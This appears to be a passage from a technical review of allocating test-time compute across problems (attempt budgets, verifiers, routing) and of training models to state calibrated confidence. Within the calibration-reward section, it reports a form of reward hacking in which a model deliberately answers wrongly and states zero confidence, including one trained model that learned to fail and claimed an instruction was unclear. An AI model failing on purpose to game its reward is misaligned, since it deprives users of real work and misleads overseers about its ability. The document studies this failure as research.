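Bae's November 2026 paper tests the general rule that harder problems should get more attempts, though it doesn't discuss CODA. Bae concludes that the rule is close to optimal only when the budget is large relative to the difficulty of the problems. Bae measures this relative size by multiplying the average number of attempts per problem by the average pass rate, which gives the average number of successes per problem if every problem got the same number of attempts.

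### Replaying stored attempts

Bae tested several allocation rules on public collections of stored attempts, most of them with 10,000 attempts per problem. Bae gave each rule the true pass rates and an average of 16 attempts per problem to allocate, with at least one for every problem. The number of attempts was fixed before sampling, so sampling on a problem continued even after an attempt succeeded.

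The best rule from the literature gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. That means 2 attempts at a pass rate of 0.8, 14 at 0.2 and 299 at 0.01. Another rule allocates attempts in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the pass rate. A third rule sorts the problems into three equal groups, easy, medium and hard, and divides the attempts among them in the ratio 21:30:45. The table shows each rule's gain over equal shares as a percentage of the gain from the best possible allocation. A negative figure means the rule did worse than equal shares.

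| Model and problems | Average pass rate | Successes per problem at 16 attempts | Attainable gain (points) | 95% target | 1 − p | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 0.013 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0% | −1% | −34% |
| Llama-3-8B, CodeContests | 0.021 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 1% | −1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 0.074 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 2% | 2% | −16% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 0.093 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 13% | 6% | −34% |
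| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 0.268 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 0.479 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 0.768 | 12.3 | 1.9 | 93% | 71% | 28% |

The best published rule captured at least half of the attainable gain when equal shares would produce four or more successes per problem, and at most 13% when they would produce 1.5 or fewer. None of Bae's test sets fell between these ranges. The three-problem example fits this pattern. With 12 attempts, equal shares produce 1.3 successes per problem, and the 1 − p rule does worse than equal shares. With 600 attempts, equal shares produce 67 successes per problem, and the rule captures about 65% of the attainable gain.

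The 95% rule fails on hard sets because it caps each problem at 16 attempts. Any problem with a pass rate below about 0.17 needs more than that to reach the target. If nearly all the problems are that hard, nearly all of them hit the cap and the rule divides attempts almost equally. A problem that needs 20 attempts then gets the same number as one that needs 2,000. The 1 − p rule has a similar weakness, since 1 − p is close to 1 for every hard problem. The three tiers move attempts towards the hopeless problems.

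True pass rates aren't available in practice, so Bae also estimated them from a similar model's record on the same problems. Compared with splitting attempts equally, giving each attempt to the problem with the largest estimated gain solved 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points more of the MATH problems for the Pythia models. On CodeContests, it solved 2.6 points more for Llama-3-8B but no more for Llama-3-70B. With a verifier that removes solved problems from the pool, Bae found that the improvement depends mainly on the quality of the estimates.

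There are reasons to be cautious about the cut-offs. The replay counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if no one could tell which one. The models are small or old by present standards, and several of the test sets share a benchmark. Bae doesn't claim the figures hold for frontier reasoning models. An average can also hide a mixture of trivial and impossible problems.

The open conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* look like a hard set. Astra's single-pass success rate was about 0.03, so 16 attempts at each conjecture would produce roughly 0.5 successes per conjecture on average. Giving the most attempts to the conjectures with the lowest estimated pass rates would be a poor plan at that budget.

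### How common the rule is

Bae surveyed 221 papers that use different amounts of computation for different inputs when running a model. By a first count, 98 of them allocate repeated attempts, and 46 of those specify how the number of attempts depends on difficulty. Harder problems get more attempts in 32 of the 46, while in the other 14 the number doesn't simply rise with difficulty. Under a stricter definition, the attempts must also be independent, the paper must compare its method with giving every problem the same number of attempts, and the method must not reduce attempts on hopeless problems. Thirteen papers meet this definition, and four more are borderline.

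These counts are rough. Software chose the 221 papers from 1,269 candidates, and nobody checked the selection independently. Language models did the first round of coding and proposed the verdicts in the final check of the full texts. A second coder went through 50 of the papers and agreed with the first coding on 41. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. Bae treats 13 as an approximate lower bound.

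The survey also doesn't show that the choices in those 13 papers were bad. Eight of them report enough to calculate the successes per problem, at least approximately. In five of those eight, the easier tests have about 4 to 17 successes per problem, a range where favouring harder problems works well. Many of the harder tests fall between 1.5 and 4, where Bae has no data, and only a few are at 1.5 or below.

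Some developers already use success rates to choose problems for reinforcement learning. They drop problems that the model always or never solves, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward.

### Estimating difficulty while sampling

A developer without success estimates can use the first few attempts to decide how to spend the rest of the budget. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, Nguyen (2026) has the model attempt every question twice, then splits the remaining budget evenly among the questions where the two answers differ. With an average of four attempts per question, this raised majority-vote accuracy for three small models by 2.0 to 3.1 points, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with giving every question the same number of attempts.

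But the model could give two different answers either to a problem it solves 40% of the time or to one where it is only guessing. Nguyen's method assigns both problems a pass rate of about 0.37. If the two answers match, it assigns a pass rate of 1, even if both are wrong.

Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, update the allocation after every round. They treat the task as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player learns what each machine pays by playing it and must choose which to play next. Here each question is a machine and each attempt is a play. In their basic method, every question gets one attempt per round until a verifier or a learned scorer accepts an answer, which is round-robin if the verifier is perfect.

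They prove that the budget needed to solve every problem with high probability grows with the sum of 1/p over the problems, apart from logarithmic factors. With equal shares, it grows with the number of problems times the largest 1/p. For a 95% chance of solving all three problems in the example, equal shares require 299 attempts per problem, or 897 in total, while round-robin requires about 305. The proof assumes that every pass rate is above zero, and it doesn't cover which problems to drop when the budget is too small to solve them all.

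On MATH-500, with an average of eight attempts per question, the basic method raised the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B solved at least once by 11.1 points compared with giving every question the same number of attempts. Much of this gain requires no skill at judging difficulty, because under an equal split, attempts still go to questions the model has already solved. When a learned scorer had to choose the final answer, the gains for two Llama models were only 1.4 and 2.5 points.

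Zuo and Zhu also tried more elaborate bandit rules, which favour questions whose scores so far are high or close to the acceptance threshold. With a perfect verifier, these rules behaved the same as the basic method. Every attempt at an unsolved question has failed, so the scores can't distinguish one unsolved question from another.

Even when every attempt fails, the variety of the wrong answers can help identify which questions are solvable. Zuo and Zhu tested a rule that gives more attempts to questions with more varied answers, using MATH-500 questions that had gone unsolved in 16 attempts. With Llama-3.2-1B, the rule sent more attempts to questions solvable within 500 attempts, and it solved more of them than the basic method did. On the unsolvable questions, the model's answers were often incomplete or badly formatted, which made them look less varied. A stronger model that writes well-formed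 wrong answers may not give the same signal.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures compute in whole attempts and assumes a fixed pass rate, but a longer attempt can have a higher pass rate. The returns from extra tokens also don't always diminish. Suppose a model never solves a problem in under 10,000 tokens but succeeds half the time with 20,000. The first 10,000 tokens bring no gain, so a rule that always spends tokens where the immediate gain is largest would never start on this problem.

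A developer can avoid this by comparing complete budgets instead of single steps. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) choose for each question the budget with the highest value of accuracy minus a weight times the compute used. They adjust the weight until total compute use meets the target. The same calculation works for token limits and numbers of attempts.

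Zhai and colleagues applied it to majority voting, where extra attempts can lower accuracy. If a problem has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time, a majority of three attempts is right only 35% of the time. They measured each question's majority-vote accuracy at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts, then trained a classifier to predict the best number of attempts from features of the question that take little compute to obtain. On MATH questions with DeepSeek-V3 and a target of two attempts on average, accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 51.7% when every question got two attempts and 57.1% for the best allocation based on the measured accuracies. The measurements came from 48 responses per question, enough for only three separate votes of 16, so luck probably inflates the 57.1% figure.

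Problems also differ in how much compute an attempt uses and how valuable a solution is. A budget can account for both by multiplying each gain by the value of a solution and dividing it by the compute the attempt uses. This often lowers the priority of hard problems further, because their attempts can use more compute. In Bae's four hardest test sets, problems with lower pass rates tended to produce longer outputs.

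Reasoning models seem to do little of this weighing themselves. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) tested them on exams in which questions with stated point values shared one token budget. According to Bae's summary of the paper, the models mostly worked through the questions one after another and did not ration their tokens.

Attempts at different problems may also depend on one another. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), the prompts for later attempts include worked answers to similar questions that the model has already solved. Solving one problem can then raise the pass rate on others, so an easy problem may be worth solving partly because it helps with a harder one.

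The paper's controlled comparison on GPQA-Diamond gives this idea weak support. The model answered 87.9% of questions correctly at least once in eight attempts with related examples and 85.9% with a fixed prompt, a difference of about four questions out of 198. If the model picks from four options, random guessing would reach 90% in eight attempts.

Finally, a model can revise an earlier attempt instead of starting again. Snell and colleagues trained a model to do this and found that using the whole budget for successive revisions worked best on easy questions, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so they picked the final answer from the whole chain of revisions.

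*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) has the model revise each solution until a revision changes nothing, then spend the remaining compute on a new attempt. Nearly half of the first revisions made no changes, and revision raised the accuracy of individual solutions by only 0.5 to 2.4 points. At equal compute, the method matched majority voting over fresh attempts on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. It was faster, though, because the model can check unchanged text in parallel. To reach the same accuracy on a subset of MATH-500, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for majority voting.

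## How errors in the estimate become wasted or missing compute

If three problems have pass rates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.01, the best way to divide 12 attempts among them is 3, 9 and 0, which gives 1.86 expected solutions. A developer who has only estimates of the pass rates applies the same rule, but the estimates are partly wrong. The table shows the losses from several such errors when the developer fixes the number of attempts in advance.

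| Estimates used | Attempts at each problem | Expected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.01 (correct) | 3, 9, 0 | 1.86 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.01 | 2, 10, 0 | 1.85 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.01 | 3, 6, 3 | 1.76 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 2, 5, 5 | 1.68 |
| None (equal shares) | 4, 4, 4 | 1.63 |
| 0.8, 0.01, 0.2 | 3, 0, 9 | 1.08 |

Halving the estimate for the middle problem lowers the expected number of solutions by only 0.005. It moves one attempt from the easiest problem, where a third attempt adds 0.032 expected solutions, to the middle one, where a tenth adds 0.027. Near the best allocation, the last attempt at each problem adds about the same amount, so small shifts barely change the total.

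Mistaking the second problem's 0.2 chance of success per attempt for 0.5 does more harm. At 0.5, six attempts would probably solve it, so the rule gives the other three to the third and hardest problem. They raise the chance of solving that problem by 0.03, but would have raised the chance of solving the second by 0.13. Swapping the estimates of the second and third problems is far worse, because nine attempts then go to a nearly hopeless problem and none to one they would probably have solved.

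The inflated estimator from the earlier ten-problem example ranks problems correctly, but it would rate these three at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.505. The attempts would then split 2, 5 and 5, which achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain over equal shares.

### Whether to attempt a problem at all

With a fixed budget, an attempt withheld from one problem goes to another. If the developer can keep the unspent money instead, the absolute level of each estimate matters more. Suppose a solution is worth as much as 20 attempts cost, and a verifier lets the developer stop at the first success. A problem with pass rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, so it is worth pursuing only if p is above 0.05. After subtracting the cost of the attempts, the developer gains the equivalent of 18.75 attempts on average from the easiest problem and 15 from the middle one, but loses 80 on the hardest.

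Rating the middle problem at 0.9 instead of 0.2 does no harm, since the developer would pursue it anyway. If the model rates it at 0.04, the developer abandons it and loses the expected net gain of 15. If the model rates the hardest problem at 0.06 instead of 0.01, the developer pursues it and needs an average of 100 attempts to get a solution worth 20. These last two errors don't change the order of the three problems, so rank correlation would not reveal them.

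A sensible developer lowers the estimate after a run of failures, which limits the loss, but this correction comes late. At a pass rate of 6%, 20 attempts in a row will all fail 29% of the time, and 20 attempts cost as much as the solution is worth.

### What a verifier changes

A verifier also helps when the budget is fixed, because once a problem is solved, its remaining attempts can go to the others. In the three-problem example, round-robin with a verifier solves 1.80 problems on average with 12 attempts, compared with 1.63 for equal shares, and it needs no estimates. An allocation method that beats equal shares may therefore still do worse than round-robin with a verifier.

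A developer who knows the pass rates can do better by always trying the unsolved problem with the highest pass rate, which solves 1.97 problems on average. This rule uses only the order of the estimates, so mistaking 0.2 for 0.5 no longer lowers the average. Ranking the third problem above the second still lowers it to 1.16 if the developer never revises the estimates.

Bae explains why round-robin is the baseline for judging other rules. Each failure lowers that problem's estimated pass rate. If nothing else distinguishes the problems, the most promising one is always the one with the fewest failures, so always trying the most promising problem next amounts to round-robin. If attempts are independent and use equal compute, and the verifier is perfect, no rule can improve on round-robin without information about the individual problems.

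### Using another model's record

Bae tested this on stored attempts. The method sorts problems into five groups by a related model's past pass rate. It then measures how the target model's pass rates vary within each group, using problems set aside for calibration. A new problem starts with its group's distribution of pass rates, and each failed attempt updates that distribution.

Bae compared three rules for choosing the next problem. Thompson Sampling draws a random pass rate from each problem's current distribution and tries the problem with the highest draw. The second rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. The third, called myopic, picks the problem whose distribution has the highest average. The table gives results for Thompson Sampling with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem.

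| Target model and problems | Source of the record | Solved by round-robin | Change with no distinguishing information (points) | Change with the record (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | Pythia-6.9B | 14.1% | −0.2 | +12.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B, MATH | Pythia-1.4B | 18.6% | +0.3 | +13.8 |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | Llama-3-8B | 48.2% | +0.1 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, CodeContests | Llama-3-70B | 5.5% | −0.1 | +4.0 |
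| Llama-3-8B, MiniF2F (formal proofs) | Llama-3-70B | 40.0% | +0.2 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | Llama-3-70B | 78.2% | +0.1 | +1.1 |

For Pythia-1.4B, the record raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%. The other two rules gained about as much on the hardest sets, so having the record mattered much more than which rule used it. Bae also tried a rule that samples until success but allows harder problems more attempts. It never beat round-robin, and it lost 4.4 points on the formal proofs.

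### How good the estimate has to be

To find out how accurate the record had to be, Bae added increasing amounts of noise to it and repeated the experiment 100 times at each level.

| Target model, MATH | Rank correlation of the record with true pass rates | Thompson Sampling against round-robin (points) | Myopic rule against round-robin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.93 | +12.2 | +12.5 |
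| Pythia-1.4B | 0.67 | +4.2 | +5.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.42 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.29 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.74 | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.53 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.40 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.24 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

The gain disappears gradually as the estimate's rank correlation falls. Thompson Sampling breaks even at a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4, and the myopic rule needs about 0.55 to break even on Gemma-2B. An estimate well above break-even can still provide little gain. At 0.67, Pythia-1.4B gets only about a third of the gain it gets at 0.93.

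In principle, weak information should never do harm, because a rule that correctly accounted for its weakness could ignore it. The losses probably come from estimating the five groups' distributions on too little data. The MATH sets have 128 problems each, so if half are used for calibration, each group's distribution is estimated from about 13 problems. With more calibration data, the break-even point might be lower.

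Most estimates that don't require past runs fell near or below break-even on the hardest sets. Predictions from word frequencies had rank correlations of 0.05 to 0.23 with the true pass rates. Predictions from language-model features, including a small model's difficulty ratings, had correlations of 0.10 to 0.46. None of these predictions improved on round-robin.

Bae also asked Gemini and Claude to judge the difficulty of the 128 MATH problems from their text. The two models' judgments agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They correlated well with the pass rates of Llama-3-70B (0.77 to 0.81) but poorly with those of the Pythia models (0.36 to 0.40). Showing the judge twenty problems that Pythia-1.4B had solved or failed raised the correlation only from 0.37 to 0.40. With 16 attempts per problem, using these judgments gained at most 1.7 points. They may be more useful for strong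 models, because a strong judge seems better able to predict those models' failures.

Sampling a smaller model to get fresh information wasn't worth the compute either. With sixteen samples per problem counted against the budget, the result was 1.7 to 4.2 points below round-robin. On hard problems the small model nearly always fails too, so its samples rarely distinguish one problem from another.

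Trial samples can be worth taking when each one is informative. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) studied neural networks that propose routes for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour. On test sets that mixed familiar and unfamiliar layouts, two of three networks had much to gain from reallocating samples between layouts. Taking 20 trial samples per layout, counted against an average budget of 100, recovered 88–93% of the gain that would be available if the information took no samples to obtain. Every tour has a length, so even a poor one helps to predict how much further sampling will improve the result. A failed proof or program provides much less information when the verifier reports only failure.

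### Good estimates can hurt on easy problems

The break-even point varies. Bae generated new attempts with three Qwen2.5 models on 200 of the harder MATH-500 problems. The 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged a pass rate of 0.16 on them. With four attempts per problem, using the record of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model raised the share of problems the smaller model solved by 2.4 points.

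When that 1.5-billion-parameter model was the target, round-robin already solved 86% of the problems with four attempts each and 91% with 16. A 7-billion-parameter model's record had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the smaller model's pass rates, well above the break-even level in the earlier experiments. Thompson Sampling with that record still scored 1.6 points below round-robin at four attempts and 4.2 points below at 16. The rule with a bonus for uncertainty scored 10.9 points below round-robin at 16.

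Round-robin leaves only a few problems unsolved on a set like this, and these have the lowest ratings in the record. Some of them are solvable, but their low ratings divert attempts to other problems. A high rank correlation over the whole set doesn't help if the errors are concentrated among the remaining problems.

Bae reduced the damage by mixing each problem's starting distribution with one that is the same for every problem, which gives low-rated problems a better chance of being tried. With 75% of the weight on the record, the 0.5-billion-parameter model kept 2.4 points of a 2.9-point gain, and the losses on the easier set disappeared. But Bae picked the 75% after seeing the results. When Bae used calibration problems to choose the weight, as planned, the model kept only 1.6 points of the gain and still lost 0.5 points in one of the two easy cases.

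### Verifiers that make mistakes

All these gains depend on the verifier rejecting wrong answers. Once it accepts an answer, the problem leaves the pool, even if the answer is wrong. Bae simulated verifiers with various error rates, again with Thompson Sampling and 16 attempts per problem. The figures are points gained over round-robin.

| Target model and problems | No errors | 1% of wrong answers accepted | 2% accepted | 5% accepted | 20% of right answers rejected |
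|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | +11.1 | +10.1 | +6.7 | +0.6 | +12.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B, MATH | +11.7 | +8.8 | +7.3 | +0.3 | +11.6 |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | +3.4 | +3.4 | +1.9 | 0.0 | +4.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, CodeContests | +3.3 | +2.7 | +1.9 | +0.3 | +3.1 |

A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers removes almost all the gain, while rejecting right answers hardly matters, because the model can solve the problem again. With a perfect verifier, round-robin wastes most of its budget on hopeless problems, and using the record helps by avoiding them. At a 5% error rate, round-robin also stops working on a hopeless problem, after 20 attempts on average, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer as a solution. For Pythia-1.4B, round-robin ended with right answers to 12.7% of the problems and wrong answers, accepted as right, to 79.4%.

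The tolerable false acceptance rate falls as the number of attempts grows, because each attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Bae calculated that Pythia-1.4B loses half the possible gain when the false acceptance rate times the number of attempts per problem reaches about 0.25. That is a rate of about 1.6% with 16 attempts and 0.4% with 64. Proof checkers and good unit tests can achieve rates this low.

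Learned verifiers mostly can't tell right answers from wrong ones on hard problems. On GPQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B rarely solves, nine reward models (models trained to score answers) had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.52, which is no better than chance. The best verifier on hard MATH-500 problems kept about half or more of the gain from reallocation. But with two attempts per problem, round-robin solved 25.6% of those problems with a perfect verifier and at most 12.6% with the learned one. Improving the verifier would therefore help far more than improving the allocation.

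As in Bae's other tests, the models were small or old, and the method requires past runs on the same problems. That requirement is realistic for reinforcement learning, which reuses training problems, and for benchmarks that developers rerun on each new model. The method is less useful for problems at the frontier of what models can solve. On the Erdős conjectures, four of the five models failed every time, so their records could not have been used to predict which conjectures Astra would resolve.

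### Estimates from the model itself

A model can estimate its chance of solving a problem without a record of earlier attempts at it. Yang and colleagues used such estimates to assign attempts on MATH-500 and AIME to the problems with the largest predicted gain, and compared the results with giving every problem the same number of attempts, for three open models. Allocating by true pass rates always worked best, but allocating by probes or stated probabilities often beat equal shares. Estimates with lower (better) Brier scores generally led to better allocations. On AIME, for example, gpt-oss-20b's stated probabilities had a better Brier score than its probe and led to better allocations.

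This is evidence that a model's own estimates can improve a fixed allocation, but the comparison is weak. Yang and colleagues count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, and in practice, finding the right attempt requires a verifier. A developer with a verifier could use round-robin, which Yang and colleagues did not test against. Their budget also counts only attempts, not the tokens a model uses to state a probability, which could be substantial relative to a short attempt.

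The probes' rank correlations were 0.54 to 0.71 on MATH-500 and 0.49 to 0.59 on AIME, above the level at which Thompson Sampling broke even in Bae's degraded-record experiment. But the three models solve 83% to 96% of MATH-500 on a single attempt, and on a set that easy even a correlation of 0.77 did harm. The most promising case is Qwen3-8B on AIME, where the average pass rate is 21% and the probe's rank correlation is 0.57. Comparing allocation guided by that probe with round-robin would directly test whether a model's own estimate is worth using when a verifier is available.

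Cruder self-assessments can be worse than no estimate. Nguyen had models label each question easy or hard, generated one answer for each easy question, and split the remaining budget among the hard ones, whose answers were decided by majority vote. A question wrongly labelled easy therefore had no vote to correct a wrong answer. With an average of four answers per question, this method lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy from 45.0% under an equal split to 43.7%, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 45.5% to 42.0%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's by half a percentage point.

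### Choosing a model for each question

An estimate can also decide which model answers a question, a practice called routing. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router for five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B model, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. A separate probe for each option predicts whether the majority of five answers will be right. The router picks the option with the highest value of

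predicted success − λ × average cost,

where the cost is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose λ is 0.4, and a cheap, a medium and an expensive option have scaled costs of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. If their predicted chances on an easy question are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the values are 0.81, 0.78 and 0.55, so the cheap option answers. If the chances on a hard question are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95, the values are 0.06, 0.38 and 0.55, and the expensive one does.

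The table gives results on 5,000 MATH questions.

| Choice of model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Always DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
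| Perfect knowledge of which models succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matches the accuracy of high effort at about 70% lower cost, but most of that saving doesn't require estimates for individual questions. Using medium effort for everything costs slightly less than the router and is 0.7 points less accurate, a difference of about 35 questions. In another test, Lugoloobi and colleagues used a probe to choose between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and medium effort. This matched the accuracy of medium effort at 17% lower cost, and that saving is a better measure of what the probe contributes.

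They report that on AIME 2025 the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort at 37% lower cost, although the costs they quote, $1.15 and $1.75, give a saving of 34%. When it matched high effort, the router sent 13 of the 30 questions to medium effort. Medium effort alone solves 25 of the 30, and high effort solves 28. If medium and high effort differ on only three questions, 13 questions picked at random would avoid all three about one time in six. The researchers also tried many values of λ on these questions, which makes a lucky match more likely. On GSM8K, the router did no better than always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

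Routing can work with estimates that are too weak for dividing attempts among questions, because its mistakes usually do less harm. Every question goes to a model, so a bad estimate never leaves a question unattempted. Often several of the models would answer correctly, so the choice among them doesn't affect accuracy, and even random routing gets 88.7% on MATH.

Routing also compares models on the same question, whereas dividing attempts compares one question with another. If every probe overestimates the chance of solving a question by 0.2, the router's choice is unchanged, but the same error could waste several attempts on that question when attempts are being divided. A router can also do well using only each model's average accuracy and cost. At λ = 0.1, those averages would lead it to choose medium effort every time.

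Averages also help when a model decides whether to pass a question on. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan et al., 2026) asked eleven models to predict whether a judge model would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The small models typically did no better than guessing. Their predictions improved greatly when the prompt included a report card listing the model's most common grade on each of five datasets. Such a card helps a model recognise a kind of question it is bad at, which may be enough for routing. It can't help divide attempts among questions from the same dataset, because it gives them all the same grade.

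The estimates in Lugoloobi and colleagues' router use little compute once the probes exist. Their fuller accounting includes the cost of having all five options read each question, which they describe as minimal, but leaves out the cost of the attempts used to train the probes. On MATH, training required at least five answers from each option to each of 7,500 questions, which would cost about $116 at the same prices. The router saves about $27 per 5,000 questions compared with high effort, so it would have to handle about 21,000 questions to recover that cost. Compared with using medium effort throughout, it saves no money at this setting, and the only benefit from the training is the extra 0.7 points of accuracy.

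## Training models to predict success and to give up

Training a router's probes takes thousands of graded attempts, which reinforcement learning with checked answers already produces. The model makes a group of attempts at each training problem, a checker grades every answer, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The share of attempts that succeed is an estimate of the model's current pass rate on that problem. If the model also states its chance of success in each attempt, the developer can reward it for stating a number close to that share.

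In ordinary training of this kind, the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated chance of success. A right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a sure solution. When Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.64 to 0.50, which is no better than random guessing. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such training makes models overconfident, and that updates that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration.

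### Rewarding an honest estimate

The usual calibration reward is the Brier score's squared error with a minus sign. If the model states a probability s on a problem with pass rate p, the reward averages −(s − p)² − p(1 − p), so stating p maximizes it. But because the outcome is random, a model that states p still receives an average penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at a pass rate of 0.6. The model can avoid this penalty entirely by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0.

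*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding 1 to the reward when the answer is right. With this method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a model that honestly reports its pass rate p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so a higher pass rate always earns more. If a right answer added only 0.5, the same model would earn p² − 0.5p on average. This is negative for every pass rate between 0 and 0.5, so on those problems the model would earn more by failing on purpose.

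In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for accuracy first and then for calibration alone. The model learned to fail, and its answers became very short. Given tan α = 2 and a simple expression to evaluate, it stated a confidence of 0.005 and replied that the instruction was unclear. The reward compares the stated confidence with the success rate across a group of answers, so luck in a single answer has little effect. The model can still increase its reward by failing every time, because a pass rate of zero is the easiest to predict.

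### Before or after the reasoning

The methods differ in when the model states its confidence and what the reward compares it with. In CoCA, Li and colleagues' method, the model states its confidence before reasoning, and the reward compares it with the group's success rate. In RLCR, COREA and DCPO, the model states its confidence after answering. RLCR compares it with that answer's correctness, COREA with the group's success rate, and DCPO, the method in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, with a mixture of the two. With equal weights and a group success rate of 25%, DCPO's target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one.

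CALIBER, which Finlay and colleagues published in June 2026, trains a model to state its probability of success twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The reward compares the first probability with the success rate of the group's 32 attempts at the problem, and the second with whether that particular answer is correct. A correct answer adds 1 to the reward.

A single outcome could also serve as the target for the first probability. The best number to state would still be p, but the target would be noisier. Using the group's success rate as the target for the second probability would be a more serious mistake, because right and wrong attempts at a problem would then have the same target, and training would not reward the model for detecting errors in its own work.

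The first probability is hard to train. All 32 attempts share one target, so if the model outputs nearly the same number each time, the rewards barely differ and provide little training signal. The rewards for correctness vary much more and outweigh this signal. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the early estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They therefore trained the first probability alone for 400 of the 500 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model, and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one. This did not harm accuracy, although training on calibration alone had ruined Li and colleagues' model. It is unclear why the results differed.

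The table gives results on 1,000 mathematics problems. Finlay and colleagues simplified the rival methods so that all used the same training procedure. The CALIBER figures are for the second probability.

| Method | Confidence stated | Compared with | 7B: ECE, AUROC, accuracy | 30B: ECE, AUROC, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | After | This answer | 0.092, 0.753, 78.6% | 0.029, 0.807, 82.6% |
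| COREA | After | Group | 0.079, 0.793, 79.3% | 0.039, 0.787, 82.7% |
| DCPO | After | Mixture | 0.059, 0.780, 78.9% | 0.027, 0.811, 81.7% |
| CoCA | Before | Group | 0.070, 0.681, 80.1% | 0.023, 0.508, 82.8% |
| CALIBER | Both | Group, then this answer | 0.028, 0.806, 78.0% | 0.022, 0.797, 81.7% |

Training for accuracy alone gave 78.9% and 83.3%, so training for calibration as well lowered CALIBER's accuracy by 0.9 and 1.6 points. CALIBER's advantage is clear for the smaller model. For the larger one, four methods have an ECE between 0.022 and 0.029, including CoCA, whose confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. All the in-domain figures are somewhat optimistic, because Finlay and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint using the same 1,000 problems they report results on.

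COREA's AUROC is about as high as RLCR's, even though COREA's reward does not train the model to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. Much of the discrimination in the table therefore probably comes from telling easy problems from hard ones.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped CALIBER's two targets. On three sets of questions outside mathematics, the swapped version had a higher ECE in all six comparisons, by 0.12 to 0.15 for the 30-billion-parameter model and by 0.03 to 0.23 for the smaller one. They describe a 400-step first stage for the swapped version, while CALIBER's first stage on the larger model lasted 100 steps, so this difference could account for some of the larger model's gap.

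### The estimate that could decide whether to start

Only the first probability is available before the model spends compute on reasoning. Finlay and colleagues don't report its ECE or AUROC, but they report its average for right and wrong answers.

| Model and problems | Accuracy | Before reasoning: right, wrong answers | After: right, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 0.785, 0.626 | 0.835, 0.545 |
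| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.641, 0.514 | 0.813, 0.540 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.429, 0.372 | 0.468, 0.339 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 0.936, 0.912 | 0.868, 0.646 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.899, 0.885 | 0.797, 0.525 |
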